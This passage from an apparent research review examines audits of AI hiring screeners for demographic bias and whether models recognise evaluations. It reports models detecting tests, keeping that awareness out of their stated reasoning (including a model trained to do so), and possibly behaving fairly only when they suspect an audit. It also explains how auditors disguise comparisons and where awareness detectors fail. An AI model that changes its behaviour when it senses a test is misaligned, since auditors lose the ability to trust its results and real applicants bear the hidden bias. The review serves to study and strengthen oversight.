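Demographic differences remained in Castleman and colleagues' own audit even when models could declare a tie. They gave some candidates explicit demographic signals, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. Models wrongly preferred White men over an equally qualified candidate in 14 percent of cases, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups. When ties were forbidden, models again selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Most of Gao and colleagues' models leaned the same way when each prompt contained only one candidate. The answer format therefore probably did not create the preference for other groups over White men.

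### Scores, yes-or-no answers and menus

A yes-or-no question can hide a difference that a score would reveal. Roy and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 to score versions of a résumé for a software job from 0 to 100. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average from 72.0 to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. A name could therefore have lowered the score as much as removing three required qualifications did without changing any answer. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested also shortlisted every candidate, leaving no rejections to compare.

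Scores create a different problem because an auditor has to decide what counts as a pass. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two of the others. An auditor who applied one cut-off to all four models would be holding them to different standards.

Even the way a prompt displays the possible answers can matter. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two established sets of fairness questions. They presented the answer choices in eleven ways, including letters, numbers, bullets and no list, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, which gave 22 versions of each question with the same meaning. They ran each version five times to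 separate the effect of the format from randomness in the models' answers.

For a typical model and topic, the format explained between 55 and 90 percent of the variation in fairness scores, depending on which of four measures was used. It could also change the direction of the apparent bias. One of the scores runs from −1 to 1, with zero as the fairest result. On questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 in the version furthest from zero and 0.005 in the closest. On physical appearance, the corresponding scores were 0.122 and −0.002. The paper reports this as a 57-fold difference, but the ratio is so large mainly because the smaller score is almost zero. The 55 to 90 percent figures also need care, because they compare the effect of the format only with random variation between repeated runs.

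The questions were about social groups in general, not about hiring. Name-swap audits are also partly protected from this problem because both applicants get the same format, so anything that raises or lowers all scores equally doesn't change the gap between them. The method Tang and colleagues propose instead also keeps the format fixed. They let two copies of a model discuss a question and measure whether giving one copy a demographic identity changes how often it abandons its position. In 8 million conversations, some models showed effects in the same direction on three different sets of questions. For example, several abandoned their position less often when the prompt described them as Black or older.

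The protection fails if the format changes how strongly a model reacts to the group itself. The reversals Tang and colleagues reported suggest this can happen, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bias estimate from one format may partly reflect that format's constraints. The evidence from hiring is mixed. The gaps Gaebler and colleagues found persisted when they reworded the prompt, but rewording is a smaller change than replacing a rating with a forced choice.

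### What a name swap leaves out

In a name-swap audit, the two applicants have the same school, jobs, hobbies and writing style, which isolates the effect of the name. But real applicants from different groups differ on average in these respects, so a model could treat the groups differently even if names had no effect on its decisions.

Real résumés contain many cues to the applicant's gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar degrees, experience and skills, then removed names, gendered words and hobbies. Their best classifier could still tell a random man's résumé from a random woman's about 82 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 percent. They had to delete the 40,000 most revealing features to bring the classifier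 close to guessing, and by then their screening algorithm performed worse.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examined which cues reveal ethnicity. The researchers generated one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made versions with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, for a total of 4,100 résumés, none with a name. Models inferred the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. (F1 combines wrong guesses and missed cases, and 1 is a perfect score.) Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the cues and about as high with only languages left, but 0.130 when the researchers removed those too. They always removed languages last, so the test did not measure how much the other cues would have revealed without them.

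Chen and Xiao designed their résumés to answer that question. Every résumé listed English as the only language, and the other cues to the candidate's background came in three strengths: explicit, community-related and subtle. All nine models identified the background every time from explicit cues. From subtle cues, the weakest model identified it 8.6 percent of the time and the best 69.0 percent. The overall rate was 75.7 percent. An employer can delete a languages field automatically, but these cues are spread through ordinary sentences, and removing them means deleting those sentences.

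A model that can identify a candidate's background may not use it, but Tan and colleagues did find different outcomes across groups. They had 18 models compare each marked résumé with its neutral original, in both orders and with ties allowed, and also score every résumé separately. Chinese men ranked highest on average, while Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest. A model's best- and worst-treated groups were on average 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points apart, both in their win rate in the comparisons and in the share of jobs in which they reached the top score.

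The marked résumés also beat the neutral ones overall, with win rates between 55.6 and 64.8 percent depending on ethnicity and type of job. Tan and colleagues deliberately left the extra section out of the neutral résumés, because almost any hobby or language listed there suggests some social background. These models may have preferred the marked résumés because they were fuller, even though a tie was allowed. That would not explain the differences between ethnic groups, whose résumés all had the section.

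Job relevance is a more serious alternative explanation, since a robotics club on a résumé might help someone applying for an engineering job. To test this, Tan and colleagues gave four models résumés that differed from the neutral version only in a line listing languages, for jobs that did not ask for any. The version with Chinese languages had the highest win rate in all four models, 0.8 to 13.3 points above the lowest. But many employers in Singapore may value Mandarin without saying so in the advertisement, and a model could have learned that.

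Chen and Xiao found only tiny differences in their separate scores. They excluded languages and used different models, jobs and ethnic groups, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Languages may influence decisions more than volunteering and hobbies do.

Writing and speaking style may also matter. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, recorded interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 recruited from the UK and Ireland. They replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. Scores were related to sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability, but the UK transcripts still scored higher after the researchers controlled for these features. Inserting names that signalled different genders, castes and regions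 into the Indian transcripts did not change the scores significantly.

The models rated Indian candidates consistently lower than UK candidates, but a name-swap audit of the Indian transcripts would have found nothing. However, the inserted names were all Indian, so the experiment does not show how a British name would have affected the ratings. The samples also differed in ways that may have led some UK participants to give better interviews. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while the UK participants had a wider range of ages and spoke English as a first language.

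*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests one feature of style in a more controlled way. The models it examined penalised hedged interview answers relative to confident ones. If one group hedges more than another, this penalty would produce a gap between the groups that swapping names could not detect.

### Rewritten résumés and summaries

Name-swap audits also keep the résumé's wording and layout fixed, though both can change decisions considerably. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 candidate profiles for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with typical file-conversion errors. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts. Six open models scored each résumé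 separately, and the researchers compared the scores to see which of two candidates ranked higher.

Rewriting both candidates' résumés in the same new style changed the result in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate model, scoring the stronger candidate higher in 78.1 percent of pairs, but 29.6 percent of its results still changed. Results for Qwen2.5-7B changed most often when the résumés contained conversion errors (47.2 percent) and least often when they were wordier (25.2 percent). Some of these changes were minor, because moving to or from a tie counted as a change and about a fifth of the pairs had equally strong candidates by design.

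This instability matters for audits in two ways. If one group has less access to polished writing or good templates, a name-swap audit will miss any resulting gap. An auditor who writes different résumés for different groups could also mistake an effect of style for discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan guarded against that mistake by assigning names at random.

Names can also affect text that another model or a recruiter reads later. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 short summaries of constructed résumés under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The assessment usually changed little too, but occasionally changed a lot. In one application for a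 chief executive's job, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

Two models then rated the applicants from 1 to 10. With a pass mark of 6, changing the name changed Gemma's decision in 2.9 percent of pairs when it read the résumé and in 10.2 percent when it read only the fourth sentence of the summary. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 5.6 and 8.8 percent. When the models read the whole summary, the figure was 4.4 percent for both. Ratings based on the résumé differed systematically between groups, while the differences in ratings based on the fourth sentence had no consistent direction. An auditor who looked only at the callback gap would therefore have approved the decisions based on the fourth sentence, even though changing the name affected those decisions most often.

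Much of this is ordinary variation between runs. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a name swap caused an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the *same* name had also caused one. Swaps between racial groups produced large changes more often than swaps within a group, which suggests that race plays some part. But the same-group names shared a surname, so those swaps changed less of the input text, which could also explain some of the difference.

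Roy and colleagues saw similar instability with Indian surnames. Overall, they found no significant difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, then scored a weakened version 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, and some went the other way, so they are not evidence of caste bias.

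### Too much bias or too little?

Audits risk overstating bias mainly when they present candidates side by side. Chen and Xiao's forced choices are the strongest evidence of this, and Rozado also found a disparity between side-by-side candidates that was not apparent when models rated résumés individually. However, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports qualitatively similar age bias whether models compared two applicants or rated one.

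Obvious cues can also inflate a result. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, such as having Malay candidates volunteer at a mosque. They say the gaps they found measure how vulnerable models are to obvious cues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

Separate-prompt audits with exact twins, which produced most of the evidence on chat models discussed so far, are more likely to understate gaps than to overstate them. Forced choices and position effects cannot explain the gaps they find, but these audits omit nearly everything that may have lowered the Indian candidates' scores in Rao and colleagues' experiment. Constructed résumés may also make screening look easier than it is. In Castleman and colleagues' study, models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often, on average, when the résumés were real.

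Nghiem and colleagues describe their results as a likely lower bound on real-world bias, because authentic résumés contain additional cues that could amplify it. This holds only if those cues affect the model's decisions in the same direction as the name. Post-training may have led models to favour Black names, as several researchers suspect, without changing how they respond to differences in schooling or writing style. A model could then favour Black names in an audit and still reject more Black applicants than equally qualified White ones, if its response to those differences outweighed its preference for the names.

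## How well models recognise tests in general

Most research on whether models recognise tests concerns chats, coding and safety tests, not hiring. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways. They ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, or train a classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When asked, recent models identify test transcripts much better than chance, but the three methods often give different results for the same model.

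### Asking the model

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of how well models recognise tests. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests and which from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

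AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model rates three test transcripts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real ones 0.5 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher rating in five of the six possible test-real pairs (all but 0.4 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and rating every test transcript above every real one would give 1.

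If the model had rated all five transcripts 0.1 higher, the AUROC would be the same. This is useful because asking a model about tests may itself raise its ratings. However, Li and colleagues point out that the question may raise some transcripts' ratings more than others, which could change the AUROC.

People are also imperfect at this task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators scored 0.819 on the chat transcripts in Needham and colleagues' collection, compared with 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.760 for GPT-4.1.

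Li and colleagues updated the measurement by having twelve models judge 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the judge answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Its rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose each judge's questions separately from a pool of 20, because a fixed set lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

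Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models scored higher within each closed family. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rise is weaker evidence of a trend over time, because its oldest model in the comparison, Haiku 4.5, is also its smallest. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

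The test transcripts include 11 from Discrim-Eval, the set of decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues released, but Li and colleagues give no separate score for these 11. A score from so few transcripts would in any case be weak evidence of how recognisable discrimination tests are.

A high AUROC shows that a model can recognise a test when asked about it afterwards. A model deciding whether to interview Lakisha Washington isn't asked, and may never consider that it might be in a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check.

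The judges also saw finished transcripts, including the replies, and the replies influenced their ratings. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by the same six models. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25 percent of the variation in ratings, although it should have explained none, since all the sessions were real.

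To find out why, the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original replies, the average ratings of the six groups of sessions differed by up to 0.147. When each judge wrote its own replies to the same messages, the largest difference fell to 0.096, and Opus 4.5's sessions went from being rated the least test-like to the most. The judges were evidently responding partly to writing style. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, the reply was a single word, so a model would have had to recognise the test from the prompt alone.

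### Reading the reasoning

Researchers usually measure verbalised awareness by having a second model search the first one's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This avoids suggesting to the first model that it is being tested, but it misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

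Models also mention tests during real use. Donnelly and colleagues found that the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, mentioned an intent to evaluate it in 9.5 percent of real chats from WildChat, a public collection. This compares with only 7.5 percent for StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests written to test safety. Some WildChat users were trying to trick the model into breaking its rules, so some of these suspicions may have been right.

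OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a comparison closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had its models continue them in a simulated workspace. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the simulations, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original sessions, the rate was 0.76 percent. This suggests that models rarely state such suspicion in real coding work, although the figure is not Astra's own false-alarm rate, because a mixture of models produced those sessions.

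Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from Astra. Statements showing awareness of being tested appeared in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Stated reasoning may become a less reliable guide as models gain more control over it. OpenAI told its models to follow rules when writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. A model with this ability could leave out remarks about tests, though the experiment does not show that Astra does so without being told to.

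### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's activations can look for recognition that the model never puts into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple classifier for each of six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua, Qin and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first and averaged the differences, which gave a direction *v*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the classifier's score is

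score = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|

A higher score means that the activations look more like those for a real user.

At the best layer of each model, these scores separated real chats from the questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs on the honesty test showed no awareness of being tested. The scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models the best classifier did no better than a random direction.

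A classifier that separates an honesty test from chats may have found some other difference between the two sets of prompts, so this result does not prove that models recognise tests without saying so. To check, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model actually recognised as tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model that recognises tests without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and to keep any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then applied ten classifiers and two other kinds of tool for interpreting activations, all built without information about what the sign meant. None of them predicted the sign consistently better than chance. The trained model is artificial, so the same tools might work better on ordinary models. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust classifier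 output indicating that a screening model has silently recognised an audit.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness internally. In June 2026, it reported that this awareness was significant in its Mythos 5 model and not always verbalised. A later measure counts a safety-test transcript only if internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts meeting this standard was 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

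In principle, this is more useful to an auditor than knowing whether a model can spot a test. But it depends on interpreting activations correctly, and cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Do the measures agree?

Nayan and colleagues compared several measures across 37 open models, most of them small (14 billion parameters or fewer). When asked whether Needham and colleagues' chats were tests, 24 models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.07.

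The researchers measured behaviour by adding different statements to harmful requests, such as that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response, and recording how often the models complied. They also measured how much rewording a prompt changed a model's answers about whether it was being tested, and how well a classifier could distinguish tests from non-tests using the model's activations.

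These six measures had little to do with one another, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by the statements added to harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79), even after the researchers controlled for model size. The opposite might seem more likely if recognising tests made models change their behaviour, though the added statements told every model outright what kind of situation it was in, so the models had little need to recognise it themselves.

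Steering means adding a direction like Heidari and colleagues' *v* to a model's activations while it runs. When Nayan and colleagues did this at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC for recognising tests fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction had almost no effect. Steering at a single layer in three other models changed the AUROC by 0.017 at most. The models' activations could therefore differ between tests and real use in a way that had little influence on their answers unless the researchers intervened strongly.

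Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things. Noise may explain some of the missing correlations, because many of these models scored close to chance on at least one measure, and noisy measures correlate weakly even when they reflect the same ability. Either way, a model's score for recognising tests poorly predicts whether it would change a hiring decision.

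### Real screening can look like a test too

Nayan and colleagues also used Devbunova's set of 5,733 prompts, which separates a prompt's format from its purpose. Some prompts from tests have a casual format, and some from real use are formatted like benchmark questions. On this set, the best model's AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly labelled over 90 percent of the benchmark-style test prompts, but they also labelled nearly all the benchmark-style prompts from real use as tests, because they had been recognising the format.

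The real-use transcripts in EvalDetectBench are chats and coding sessions, so its scores do not show how well a model can distinguish an audit from a genuine screening call. That is probably much harder than distinguishing an exam question from a request for coding help, because a genuine screening call may well look like a benchmark question too, with a fixed template and a one-word answer.

Li and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real requests always come from a person, which would mislabel automated traffic such as email-sorting software. But for four of the six leading closed models, the questions they selected included one about whether the interaction felt natural. It listed signs such as spontaneous phrasing or an informal tone, which a genuine request from screening software would not have.

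Models can also interpret the same clue differently. One test transcript contained a request for a spreadsheet and a statement that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task to be practical work, reasoning that real workflows also include review criteria. GPT-5.4 was wrong, but its reasoning would be sound for a screening prompt from an employer that reviews its software's decisions.

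### When most suspected tests are real applications

False alarms matter because audits are probably a tiny share of the calls a deployed screener handles. As an invented example, suppose that one call in 1,000 comes from an audit, and that a model flags 90 percent of audit calls and 20 percent of real screening calls as tests. Out of a million calls, the model would flag 900 of the 1,000 audit calls and 199,800 of the 999,000 real ones. Audits would therefore make up 900 of the 200,700 flagged calls, or about 0.45 percent.

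If this model changes its behaviour whenever it classifies an application as a test, it will do so for 222 real applicants for every audit application. A fifth of real applicants would then receive the changed behaviour.

The audit can still be badly wrong. Suppose that the callback gap is 3 points in favour of White names when the model suspects nothing, and zero when it suspects a test. The audit would find a gap of 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 points, because the model is unsuspecting in only a tenth of audit calls. Among real applicants, the gap would be 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points. If suspicion has the same effect on real applications as on audit ones, the amount by which the audit understates the real gap is

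(flag rate in audits − flag rate in real calls) × (gap without suspicion − gap with suspicion)

which here is (0.9 − 0.2) × (3 − 0) = 2.1 points.

In this formula, the audit's error depends on the difference between the two flag rates, not on how rare audits are. Rarity determines how many real applicants the model wrongly flags as tests. If the model also flagged 90 percent of real calls, the gap would be 0.3 points in both settings and the audit would be accurate, even though the model flagged almost every call as a test.

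A model that accounted for how rare audits are would seldom conclude that it was in one. In the example, a flag is 4.5 times as likely in an audit as in a real call, which raises the odds of an audit only from 1 to 999 to 4.5 to 999. To reach even odds, the model would need a clue about a thousand times more common in audits than in real applications. A tidy profile is much weaker evidence than that, but two identical résumés under different names might be strong enough.

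It is unclear whether models weigh evidence in this way. The two flag rates also can't be derived from AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks transcripts, not the threshold at which it treats one as a test. Of two models with an AUROC of 0.89, one could treat nearly every screening call as a test and the other almost none.

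## Hiring audits that hide the comparison

If models treat applicants equally only because they recognise an audit, a gap should appear once the auditor hides the comparison. Two studies from 2026 tested this by giving the candidates in each prompt different applications as well as different names. For appeals for charitable aid, gaps between groups were larger when the comparison was hidden. For job applications, hiding the comparison revealed no measurable penalty for Black names, even though the models recognised nearly all the undisguised comparisons as fairness tests.

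### Larger gaps in charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen models on 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the texts by hand, using about 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. Each appeal had a name that suggested one of four races and one of two genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5. They also saw bundles of two to five appeals, and either ranked the appeals or divided $10,000 among them.

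The transparent bundles repeated the same appeal under a White, a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian name. In the disguised bundles, each name came with a different story, such as losing a job after months of weak sales or wrecking a car in an accident.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants smaller advantages. In the rankings, Black claimants did about as well as White ones. Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, or about one place in every fifteen rankings, which reversed the advantage they had in the ratings.

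The disguise made the most difference when the models divided money. In transparent bundles that varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised bundles, it did so 2 percent of the time for race and 28 percent for gender. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102.

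Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent bundles as audits and given the socially desirable answer, but offers two other explanations. The models may have responded to a familiar kind of prompt from their training without inferring its purpose. Or they may have split the money equally because that is the right answer when two appeals are identical.

The dollar figures probably overstate the effect of the disguise. They average the size of the gaps regardless of which group received more, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. These differences can appear when a model compares four different stories, but not when it splits the money equally. Suppose a model ignored race, but the amounts it gave varied for other reasons with a standard deviation of $1,000. After 120 disguised bundles, the averages for two racial groups would still typically differ by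 about $100. Lukk does not estimate how much of the $121 is due to chance.

*AgentFairBench* made a related mistake in an early draft. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the difference between two identical runs, and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. It later proved that bell-shaped noise produces a ratio of about 2.25 without any bias, because the highest and lowest of six numbers tend to be further apart than two numbers are.

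### Hiding race among differences in quality

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's pattern extends to hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each field, they combined 12 invented profiles without names from *AgentFairBench* with the 40 names Lukk used, which gave 480 applications.

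Each model rated every application from 1 to 5 and, in a separate prompt, gave it a yes or a no. It also ranked bundles of four candidates, with ties allowed. The researchers built four kinds of bundle, with 150 of each kind per field.

| Bundle | Names | Applications | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-only | One White, one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian | Identical | Measure the effect of race when the comparison is obvious |
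| Detail-only | Four of the same race and gender | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | Check whether models treat an irrelevant detail in the same way as race |
| Disguised | One White, one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian | Four levels of quality | Measure the effect of race when the comparison is hidden |
| Placebo | Four of the same race and gender | Four levels of quality | Show how often the method finds a gap that isn't there |

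A single disguised bundle cannot reveal a racial preference, because the candidates ranked higher may have stronger applications. The researchers therefore rotate the names across quality levels. The schedule below has the structure Lukk used for disguised race bundles, with 1 as the strongest application and 4 as the weakest.

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
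|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Over the four prompts, each group appears once at every level of quality and once in every place on the list. A model that ranks purely by quality gives the White candidates ranks of 1, 4, 2 and 3, and the Black candidates 2, 3, 1 and 4. Both groups average 2.5. Suppose that in prompt C the model instead puts the White candidate first and the stronger Black candidate second. The White average improves to 2.25 and the Black average worsens to 2.75, a gap of half a position. Someone who saw only prompt C would see two good candidates in a debatable order.

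More generally, the method treats each rank as a sum:

rank = 2.5 + effect of quality + effect of list position + effect of name + noise

Averaging over the four prompts cancels out the effects of quality and list position, which leaves the effect of the name. This assumes that a name matters equally at every level of quality. If the name affected only one of the four levels, the average would be about a quarter of the effect at that level.

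Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally showed what happens when names aren't properly rotated across applications. To check whether wording mattered, they had models rate some of the job applications under reworded instructions. A flaw in the schedule gave Black names weaker applications, which had scored 0.43 points lower than those given White names under the original instructions. As a result, Black-named candidates appeared to face a large penalty under one rewording, averaging 3.01 points to White-named candidates' 3.43. When the researchers reassigned the names so that each application had equal numbers from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black-named candidates and 3.17 for White-named ones.

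### Recognition depends on how the question is asked

To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed the model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list: routine processing, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, generating synthetic data, or "cannot determine". In the other, it answered in its own words, and they used a keyword rule to identify the answers that described a fairness or bias test.

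The table shows how often the models called each kind of request a fairness test and how often they gave all four candidates the same rank. The figure for single applications chosen from a list is the average of the five models' rates.

| Request | Fairness test, chosen from a list | Fairness test, in own words | All four candidates tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-only bundle | 100% | 89% | 100% |
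| Detail-only bundle | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised bundle | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Placebo bundle | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| Single application | 50% | 0% | not applicable |

The models could recognise the race-only bundles with either question. Whether they could recognise the disguised bundles depends almost entirely on which question is used. The list includes a fairness test, which a model may not have considered on its own, and the model then only has to judge whether that option fits better than the other four. Li and colleagues raised a similar concern about questions that mention evaluation outright, so they added three indirect questions to their pool.

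The placebo bundles confirm that the list is a poor detector of hidden racial comparisons. They contain none, yet the models called them fairness tests slightly more often than they did the disguised bundles. Vohra and Ravikiran count these answers as false positives, which is right if the question is whether the model noticed a contrast between races. But the placebo bundles did come from a fairness audit, so a model that found the request artificial and suspected a test was not wrong.

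The open-ended question could instead undercount how often models recognise a test. A model that described a disguised bundle as a test of ranking ability would have recognised one, but its answer would presumably not count towards the 2 percent. Vohra and Ravikiran also did not check the keyword rule against human judgement. They treat 2 percent as a lower bound and 70 percent as an upper bound.

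Models also differed greatly when choosing from the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 called every disguised bundle a fairness test, while Sonnet 5 did so for 48 percent and Qwen3.5 for 33 percent. For single applications, the rate ranged from 10 percent for Sonnet 5 to 96 percent for Gemini.

None of these requests came from a real employer, so the results do not show how often the models would mistake genuine screening for a test. Without that rate, an auditor cannot work out how much recognizing a test distorts an audit. The models also gave their opinions only when asked afterwards, so they may not have suspected a test while ranking the candidates.

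### No detectable penalty for Black names in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three answer formats and four name contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's). About two of these would look significant by chance alone at the usual threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests. None remained significant. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring reversed between ratings and rankings. They found no reversal, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as Lukk reported.

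In yes-or-no decisions, the models shortlisted 56 percent of job applicants. The callback rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names. When the models submitted their decisions through a function call, as they might in screening software, the gap was 1.5 points in favour of Black names. Neither gap was statistically significant.

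The ratings instead slightly favored Black-named job applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones on the five-point scale. That is about half the advantage Lukk found in aid, and the lending result was almost the same. Both intervals narrowly excluded zero before the correction for multiple tests. *AgentFairBench*, which also presents one application at a time, found a similar pattern in a larger version of its audit, with four models and 7,909 decisions. Four of its 34 combinations of model, field and instructions showed a significant difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. In one, a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50.0 percent of applications with White men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names. However, the four results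 became significant only after the team added twelve profiles to the original twelve, the ones Vohra and Ravikiran used.

No model described any of the single applications as a fairness test in its own words, which is weak evidence that recognition did not cause the lean toward Black names. Differences between the models add little evidence about the cause. Gemini chose "fairness test" for nearly all single applications and was the only one of the five models whose hiring ratings did not favour Black names, but it was also the only one that reasoned before answering. The other four show no clear relationship between recognition and the rating gap.

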